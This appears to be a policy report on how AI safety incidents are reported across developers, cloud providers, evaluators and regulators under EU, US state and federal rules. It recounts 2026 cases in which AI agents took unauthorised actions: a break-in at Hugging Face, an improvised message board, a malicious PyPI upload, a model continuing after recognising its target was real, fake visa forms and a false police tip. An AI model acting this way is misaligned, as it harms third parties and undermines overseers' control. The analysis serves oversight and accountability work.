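It works much less well if the customer is the attacker. The alert then goes to X, who holds the only readable copy of the evidence. Anthropic would have to decide whether to cut X off, or tell an authority, based on an alert it could not check. Anthropic can reduce this risk by choosing which organisations may use the system, though a trusted organisation can still have a dishonest administrator.

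Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no data retention; on Bedrock, this option lasts until the end of 2026. OpenAI also offers zero retention to eligible customers. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that in August OpenAI announced a way to monitor for safety problems without keeping prompts. Metz reported that OpenAI was also testing a service that would hide prompts from the company even while its computers processed them. A law requiring OpenAI to hand over a suspect's prompts would achieve nothing if they were hidden this way. Lawmakers could still require the company to keep account details, times of use and automated alerts.

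### What companies building on a model may ask for

The EU's AI Act gives companies a right to information about a model they want to build on, but not about the model's other users. Under Article 53(1)(b), the developer must prepare and update documentation that gives these companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do and enables them to meet their own duties under the Act. Article 53(1)(a) requires fuller documentation, which the developer must give to the Commission's AI Office on request.

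| Information | Companies building on the model | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable uses and licence | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters (weights) | Yes | Yes |
| Type and origin of training data | Yes | Yes, in more detail |
| Training methods, compute and energy use | Not on the list | Yes |
| Results of evaluations | Only as needed to understand the model's limits | Yes |
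| Test strategies and adversarial testing | Not on the list | Yes, for models in the most heavily regulated category |

The duty to inform companies is "without prejudice" to the protection of trade secrets, but the Act does not explain what happens when an item on the list is a trade secret. Many developers keep the number of parameters confidential, for example, yet it is part of the minimum documentation. A developer would have a weak argument for leaving it out, because the Act names it explicitly. The developer would have a much stronger case for withholding its source code or exact mixture of training data, which a company rarely needs in order to use the model safely.

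Trade secrecy is no reason for developers to refuse the AI Office information, because its staff have a duty of confidentiality. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have promised to answer companies' requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days.

Once the Act's high-risk duties apply, Article 25(4) will go further for high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess whether people can repay a loan. It will require the provider of such a system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

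Suppose a bank builds a loan-assessment system on D's model. It could ask D how accurate the model is for applicants of different ages, which known errors matter for lending, and how much notice it will get before D changes the model. D could share the test results but withhold the test questions, so that other developers could not train models on them. The Act's preamble says that suppliers should not have to compromise their trade secrets, but D could hardly use this to justify withholding a known error that made the bank's system unlawful.

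If the bank buys the model through C1, its supplier may be C1, which does not know how D tested the model. The bank should also sign an agreement with D, or have C1 get the information from D. The bank also has to arrange its own record keeping, because the high-risk rules require providers and users to keep the system logs under their control for at least six months. It could not rely on a cloud service that deletes prompts after 30 days.

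### How much companies disclose publicly

People who neither regulate a model nor build on it depend on what the developer publishes. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures these disclosures. The December 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, covering how they built their main model, what it could do and how people used it. A company got one point for each indicator if it had disclosed enough. Companies could send in their own information, and the researchers searched public sources for information on those that did not.

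The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers changed some indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, so the fall does not mean that every company became more secretive. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each.

Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, along with training data and the use and effects of models after release. Ten of the 13 companies published none of the information the researchers wanted on environmental impact, such as energy use. A company with a low score hasn't necessarily broken the law, since it may have given the same figures privately to the AI Office. Some developers may not have figures on use after release. Anthropic, for example, would need help from the cloud companies that resell Claude to count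 and describe all of its users.

### Embedded evaluators

Outside testers can check some of what a developer does not publish, but they have usually depended on the developer for access. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API in June. OpenAI also gave METR a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI provided some other facts by answering a questionnaire. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account.

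Some testers need to keep their prompts secret from the developer. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because the retention rule would have exposed its private questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google let an evaluator test a model using prompts that Google could not see, so only the evaluator could report what it had asked.

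In September 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

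METR's arrangement with Anthropic is more independent. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Their access was broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without approval, though Anthropic can remove certain information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom bank regulators station inside large banks, but METR's access depends on a voluntary agreement rather than the legal powers those inspectors have.

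OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

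These evaluators can see training checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different stages of training), monitoring records and some of the training data, which METR did not list among what it received in June. But they do not have the access that Altman promised. Mowshowitz points out that they cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, can speak only to certain staff and will not check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, but readers would not learn what the information was.

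None of the reported terms gives evaluators access to systems that cloud partners run. METR's access at Anthropic is comparable to that of Anthropic's staff, so it probably has the same limits. METR could examine how Anthropic handled a suspicious direct customer, but could not read that customer's prompts on Bedrock, because AWS does not give them to Anthropic. It could presumably read Anthropic's training logs from rented machines, but not the cloud provider's records of who entered the building or copied data from its storage. To read those records, METR would need the provider's consent or an audit right in Anthropic's cloud contract that extends to outside evaluators.

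From 1 January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. Because the duty falls on the developer, an auditor may face the same limit as METR unless the developer has arranged access to its cloud providers' records in advance.

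## Rules for reporting safety incidents across company lines

An evaluator working in a developer's offices may see a model misbehave before the developer's managers do. The rules for reporting safety incidents determine whether an authority then learns of it. Each rule has five parts: the event to report, the company that must report it, the knowledge that starts the reporting period, the length of that period, and the recipient of the report.

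The table applies these five parts to the main rules. The Californian figures come from Counsel Stack's copy of SB 53, and the 72-hour figure for New York and Illinois comes from *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Data-protection law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The last two rows cover a statement by the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy, and advice from three US agencies: the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA.

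| Rule | Event | Company bound | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | The developer discovers it | 15 days; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Essentially the same | Frontier developer | The developer learns of it | 72 hours | The state |
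| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | Provider of a model in the most heavily regulated category | Not specified | Without undue delay | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | Providers that signed the code | The provider becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | The same |
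| EU data-protection law | Breach of personal data | Processor, then controller | Each company becomes aware of it | Without undue delay, then 72 hours | The controller, then the authority |
| Super Intelligence Force statement | Incidents involving a developer's models | AI developers | Not specified | Immediately | Federal officials |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Control incidents and near-misses | None, because the practices are voluntary | None | None | NIST and NSA |

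### What counts as an incident

SB 53 covers four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury. The second is a loss of control over the model that causes death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

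In the invented case, a thief who copies D's weights from C1's machines has therefore not caused a reportable incident in California unless someone gets hurt. Without an injury, D would have no duty to report the theft even if C1's network records proved it. The whistleblower provisions define the same term more widely and, according to FindLaw, also cover a theft of weights that leads to property damage or loss. The reporting duty does not use that wider definition.

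The deception category is hard to apply to shared projects because it covers deception "against the frontier developer". If D's model deceives an evaluation contractor on the contractor's own systems, D could argue that the model deceived the contractor rather than D. A court might respond that the contractor was monitoring the model on D's behalf, but the statute does not settle the point.

Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout (an AI agent escaping its test environment) had clearly met the state definition by the end of November 2026. However, TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by AI agents that four developers disclosed between July and October. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. The writer, an executive at the security company Mitiga, puts the true number above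 80. He has a commercial interest in a high count, but the figure of roughly 30 comes from the developers' own disclosures.

The EU's definition also depends on harm. DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

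Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that it did, but that similar duties may not arise in future incidents. Fischer and Presta are less sure that it did, because the attack arguably caused none of the harms listed in the Act. The European Commission's guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

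The definition's wording supports the concern about future incidents. If a model escapes and engineers catch it before it does damage, none of the listed events has happened. The Act's duties also may not apply to a model that a developer uses only internally, because they fall on companies that place models on the market.

OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by 24 November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Fines for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026). A developer facing a fine of that size would have good reason to ask the EU's courts what the definition covers.

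Developers that signed the code of practice can less easily make this argument, because they promised to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including theft of the weights. Meta declined to sign in July 2025. A company that hasn't signed still has the duty in Article 55, but can argue for a narrower reading of it.

### When the clock starts

California's SB 53 clearly starts the 15-day reporting period when the developer discovers the incident, although an analysis by the California State Assembly describes it as starting with the incident itself. Anthropic took 72 days to notice that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, according to TechRadar, and none of those days would have counted toward the deadline. SB 53 does not define discovery, so a developer might claim that it discovers an incident only when it finishes investigating.

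The EU code leaves less room for delay. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) notes that its deadlines depend on the severity of the incident. A developer that signed the code has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental-rights law. It must report even if it has only a reasonable suspicion that its model was the cause.

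The first report can leave out the root cause. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has also published a reporting template and made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. SB 53 similarly lets a developer amend its first report. Both sets of rules make it harder to justify delaying a report until every fact is certain.

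All these deadlines depend on when the developer learns of the incident, so a partner that is slow to tell the developer can delay the report without reducing the time the developer has to file it. Suppose thieves use a stolen copy of D's model in a cyberattack that injures several people. On day 0, C1 finds evidence that the copy came from D's machines. It tells D on day 10, and D confirms the finding on day 13.

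| Rule | Latest report if D's clock starts with C1's notice | Latest report if it starts with D's confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| California | Day 25 | Day 28 |
| New York and Illinois | Day 13 | Day 16 |
| EU code, as a cybersecurity breach | Day 15 | Does not apply if C1's notice gave D a reasonable suspicion |

If the attack still threatened lives when D learned of it, California's 24-hour rule would require a warning by day 11. C1 would break none of these rules by staying silent for ten days. Replacing California's usual deadline with New York's would bring the report forward by 12 days. Requiring C1 to tell D within one day would bring the report forward by nine days under every rule in the table, and would let D start protecting its systems nine days earlier.

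### When a partner learns first

Data-breach law already includes this step. If the stolen files contained personal data that C1 held for D, C1 would have to tell D, and D would have to tell the authority.

California's data-breach law follows a similar pattern. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it covers businesses that own, license or maintain the data, and consumers must receive notice within 30 days. A business that only maintains the data for someone else must notify the owner immediately after discovering the breach.

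This model works because the processor only has to recognise that someone accessed the data without permission, not judge how much harm the breach might cause. The same reporting chain would suit a theft of weights or a break-in at a data centre, but would do little about a model that deceives its developer.

The AI rules contain no equivalent duty for cloud providers. The next table compares the position of three partners that learn of an incident before the developer does. None of them is the developer of the model concerned, and the table excludes duties under contracts and securities law.

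| Rule | Cloud provider | Evaluation contractor | Investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | No duty; may use the public reporting channel | The same | The same |
| EU Article 55 and the code | No duty; may report to the developer or the AI Office | The same; its staff may use the whistleblower tool | No duty; may report to the developer or the AI Office |
| EU data-protection law | Must tell the controller if it handles the affected personal data on the controller's behalf | The same | Usually no duty, because it holds no such data |
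| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Receives lessons from incidents | Should follow the practices if it runs the tests | No task |

A right to report is less useful to a contractor whose confidentiality agreement forbids it to discuss the tests. The EU's whistleblower tool can help because it is open to the model provider's contractors as well as its employees. Help Net Security reports that users can remain anonymous while answering the AI Office's follow-up questions through a secure inbox. A company that builds on someone else's model can also complain to the Commission under Article 89(2) that the model's provider has broken its duties, including the duty to report serious incidents. But such a complaint concerns the provider's conduct and is a poor way to raise an urgent alarm.

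Developers that signed the EU code must look for incidents in outside sources such as police reports, news stories, social media, research papers and incident databases, without waiting for complaints. They must also make it easier for companies building on the model, users and others to report incidents, by telling them about any direct channels to the developer or the authorities.

Suppose a bank's customer-service assistant, built on D's model, sends customers' savings to a fraudster. D may have no access to the conversations, so it depends on the bank to recognise that the model was involved. The code requires D to tell the bank where to send a report, but does not require the bank to send one. D can use the flow-down clause in its contract to require the bank to report. If the bank bought the model from C1, C1's contract with the bank must also contain the clause.

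The AI Act will put a firmer duty on businesses that use high-risk systems, such as those for assessing loans. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that Article 73 requires the provider of such a system to report serious incidents to a national authority. The provider generally has 15 days, but less for deaths and the gravest disruptions. Once the high-risk duties apply, a business that identifies a serious incident while using such a system must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025) gives the example of a business that has safety information the provider lacks. This goes further than the data-breach model because the authority hears from both the supplier and the company closest to the harm.

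Several companies' systems may contribute to one incident. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that a single system causes each incident. It cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another and raised prices without any agreement between sellers. In such a case, each company could examine its own system, find no malfunction and report nothing. The words "directly or indirectly" in the Act's definition of a serious incident allow for shared causes, so the Commission could fix much of this problem in its guidance. The Commission would also need to tell companies to report an incident even when they can see only their own part in it.

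### The federal position in the United States

The United States had no general federal statute on reporting dangerous AI behaviour when CNA reviewed the law on 16 September 2026. Other laws could apply if, for example, the behaviour exposed personal data or caused a cyber incident that mattered to a listed company's investors. If a developer discovered alarming behaviour in a test and it had no such consequence, the developer might have no clear duty to disclose it.

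Members of Congress have proposed several remedies. One bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts.

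The White House has demanded incident reports without waiting for Congress. President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In the following days, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed visa applications on a live government website, the force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents and move quickly to remedy any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

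The statement described this as a national security duty, not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The task force also warned that it would not tolerate late reports but specified no penalty for them, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. A task force cannot create a fine by issuing a statement. Developers may still comply because they want government contracts and good relations with the officials deciding how to regulate them.

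At its first formal meeting, the force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Clayton said on 17 October that the force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The force's recommendations are due within 120 days of its creation, or by 1 February 2027. Clayton referred to "frontier labs and other participants", which could include cloud providers and evaluators, but he did not describe their duties. If Michael's process accepts reports only from developers, C1 will still be unable to use it to report evidence that D has overlooked.

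On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes them in detail. The practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight of it or the operator's limits on its task. A near-miss is an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

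These definitions cover escapes that harm nobody, which the state laws and probably the EU Act leave out. They exclude an agent that acts on an attacker's instructions, so a successful jailbreak would not qualify. Copying D's weights in a theft would not be a control incident either, because the agent did nothing. C1's evidence of the theft would instead fall under ordinary cybersecurity rules, if any applied.

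Under the practices, the organisation running the agent does most of the work. It should preserve logs and model weights, notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, and share timelines and transcripts with them. After making any legally required reports, it should voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses. An evaluation contractor that runs a test on its own systems is part of the intended audience and should take these steps itself.

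Under the practices, as National Law Review describes them, the operator should share lessons with infrastructure providers after an incident, but the providers have no separate task of detecting or reporting one. The operator should also monitor the host machines and the network. On rented equipment, some of the monitoring records belong to the cloud provider, so D can follow this advice fully only if C1 has agreed to supply them. TechRadar makes the related criticism that the document's named audience excludes companies that an agent attacks, although their access logs may be the best independent evidence of what the agent did.

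NIST has recognised that contracts need to fill this gap. Participants at its May workshop called for stronger terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. NIST now plans to revise its main incident-response guidance and examine what AI companies need to share and report, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST's workshop presentation, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguished sharing, a continuing exchange among many organisations, from reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority. C1 could therefore take part in information sharing without having a duty to report.

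California law could give a federal reporting scheme more force. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws or guidance whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to SB 53's, or stricter. A developer could then follow the federal standard instead, and breaking it would violate California law. The October practices would be a weak candidate because they set no deadline for telling the government. A process from Michael with a firm deadline and a wide enough definition might qualify, even if Congress never made it compulsory.

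### What happens to the reports

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 in *Trust but Verify* as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies choose many of their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and officials check the claims. They identify sorting incident information as one of California's early decisions, and conclude that the state will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

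Sorting reports is especially important when the evidence comes from a partner. As in New York and Illinois, officials do not have to review a report from C1, even if it contains network logs that D has never seen. Officials could address this without a new law by first reading outside reports that include technical records or come from a company that works directly with the developer.

Widening the definition of an incident to include near-misses would bring in more evidence. Hoefer argues that near-misses can show which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing, and cites the think tank GovAI, which recommends including them in reporting rules. The number of reports need not be overwhelming. Even TechRadar's higher estimate of 80 incidents over about four months is roughly one per working day, though a rule that covered every near-miss would produce more reports.

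Hoefer also warns that a candid report may show what engineers knew and when, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as well as a safety researcher. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests. But the attorney general, who enforces the law, may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

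In a shared project, one company's report can also incriminate another. If C1 describes a theft in full, it may reveal that D ignored a warning, or that C1 itself waited ten days to give one. A company's lawyers might then advise it to use the public channel sparingly, or not at all. Lawmakers could make companies less afraid to report by barring prompt reports from being used in penalty proceedings against the company that filed them, while still letting investigators obtain the underlying logs.

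## Who knew and who reported in the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI developers disclosed several incidents in which their models had acted on other organisations' systems during tests. For four of these incidents, company reports and government documents contain enough dates to trace who knew what and when.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing how well two models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI ran the tests on its own systems, without an evaluation contractor. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that it had been attacked by an autonomous AI agent and had told law enforcement, though it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

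OpenAI did not know either. In its August technical report, OpenAI describes how the two companies found the connection. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, and staff traced it to one of the tests.

On 20 July, they found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and warned Hugging Face. It replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials in its response to the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. This evidence pointed to OpenAI, but it is unclear when Hugging Face found it. The companies made the connection within a day of comparing records, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

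OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to similar activity in a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff said there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. They shut the server down and the next day reported the weakness to JFrog, which makes the server's software. Testing resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

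According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance at the time. JFrog, however, heard about the flaw in its software within a day. Security teams have long had routines for reporting software flaws to the company that can fix them. OpenAI was still reviewing its process for misbehaving models in August.

Outside investigators concentrated on the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) notes that OpenAI set the period in scope as 7 to 13 July. All three warnings came before that period, so most of the evidence about what OpenAI's staff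 knew beforehand comes from OpenAI.

### Tests in a contractor's environment

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. All six involved an environment supplied by Irregular, an evaluation contractor. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

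The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, identified all three incidents the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. It initially reached only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic had transcripts of what its models wrote and did. It said that it and Irregular could both have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, so Irregular probably also had useful records. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that its target was a real system, and continued anyway. The evidence was in the transcripts from the start, but Anthropic did not identify the incidents until July.

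PyPI, a public library of Python code, saw part of another incident. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to it, and PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had run it. PyPI could recognise the package as malicious, but probably could not tell that it came from an Anthropic test. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company, which was among the three organisations Anthropic notified. Anthropic also told PyPI, but did not mention notifying the owners of the other 14 systems.

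By September, Anthropic had extended its search and found a fourth case. All four occurred in tests built by the same contractor, Irregular, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic notified the affected parties because it had found the incidents, even though Irregular had built the tests.

Irregular was not involved in every incident of this kind. OpenAI said that incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute were separate from the Hugging Face attack, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test, according to @IT's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化*, which shows that a tester can also make an incident public. Meta disclosed an incident on 5 August, and in September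 Google confirmed one from May. Without evidence of who ran those tests, neither incident can be attributed to Irregular.

A contractor that works for several developers may be the first to see that one faulty set-up affects all of them. If its confidentiality agreements forbid it from discussing one client's tests with another, each developer may have to find the fault on its own.

### The Australian Medicare portal

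In June, OpenAI asked an agent to research spending on medicine. The agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It viewed public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal, learned of the intrusion from OpenAI almost three months later.

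On 23 November, the minister responsible for the agency released nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used them to reconstruct the following dates, all in Australian time. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review that followed the Hugging Face attack and covered billions of test and training runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September.

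Most accounts use the 84-day figure from Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. That count runs from 18 June, the date in California when the agent entered the portal, to 10 September, the date in Australia when the email arrived. With both dates in the same time zone, the delay was 83 days. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to record the incident, and knew of it for at least the other 29.

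OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They opened the email on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. By 15 September they had confirmed the weakness, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and taken the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September.

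### The US visa forms

An Anthropic test model submitted 20 applications through the US State Department's public visa website. All were incomplete, so the department did not process them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The department counted one application in May and 19 in August.

Reports give different years for the August visa applications. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates them to 2026, while *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), from the partisan outlet PJ Media, dates them to 2025. If 2026 is right, the model submitted them after Anthropic had begun reviewing its cybersecurity tests for unauthorised internet use. If 2025 is right, they went unnoticed for about 13 months.

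Anthropic first searched for incidents as serious as those it disclosed in July, then for milder ones. The White House said that Anthropic discovered this later group of incidents in late September and contacted the Super Intelligence Force on 9 October. PJ Media dates the first contact with officials to 8 October. Anthropic published a report on 9 October and said it had notified each agency involved, but did not name the agencies. The State Department separately confirmed the visa applications.

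Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* describes a test, from the same report, that may have led to the applications. Anthropic asked an unreleased model to complete a practice version of a government form. When the practice version failed to open or closed by accident, the model submitted the real form instead, several times during the test.

Another Claude model sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. The police said that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and notified them on 7 October. A spam filter had kept the tip from homicide investigators, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

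### The delays compared

The table lists the four cases and the Philadelphia tip. "Unknown" means that the available accounts do not establish the date. Services Australia, the State Department and the Philadelphia police are public authorities as well as victims.

| Case | Event | Developer knew | Others first knew | Developer told the victim | Authority told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
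| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face: by 16 July | 20 July | Law enforcement: by 16 July, by Hugging Face. EU AI Office: unknown, by OpenAI | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's first three contractor incidents | April for the earliest; others unknown | 24 July | Irregular and the two organisations reached: 27 July. Third organisation: unknown | 27 July for two; unknown for the third | Unknown | 30 July |
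| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Services Australia: 11 September | 10 September | Signals Directorate: 15 September | 24 September |
| Visa forms | May and August | Late September | State Department: unknown | Unknown, but by 9 October | White House: 8 or 9 October | 9 October |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | 28 September | Police: 7 October | 7 October | Police: 7 October | 9 October |

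The table covers only disclosed incidents, so it doesn't show how many went unreported. It also omits incidents that no company has found, which have no end date, so the recorded delays may be shorter than the typical delay across all incidents. Mint reports that an AI expert interviewed by Reuters suspected that other incidents at leading companies had gone undetected or undisclosed. METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

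The cases also depend on one another. Hugging Face publicly disclosed that it had been attacked, and OpenAI's account of that attack prompted Anthropic's review. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in a review it began after the same attack. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intruders, both developers might have started their reviews later.

### When nobody noticed

The longest delays came before the developer knew about an incident. Anthropic took at least 85 days to learn of the earliest contractor incident and then, within three days, notified the victims it could reach. For the Philadelphia tip, discovery took 72 days and notification took another nine. The Medicare intrusion was not recorded for up to 54 days and was not reported for another 29.

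Deadlines that run from discovery do not shorten the part of these delays that comes before discovery. A 72-hour deadline for telling the victim would have brought the notice forward by 26 days in Australia and six in Philadelphia, but would have made no difference in the contractor incidents.

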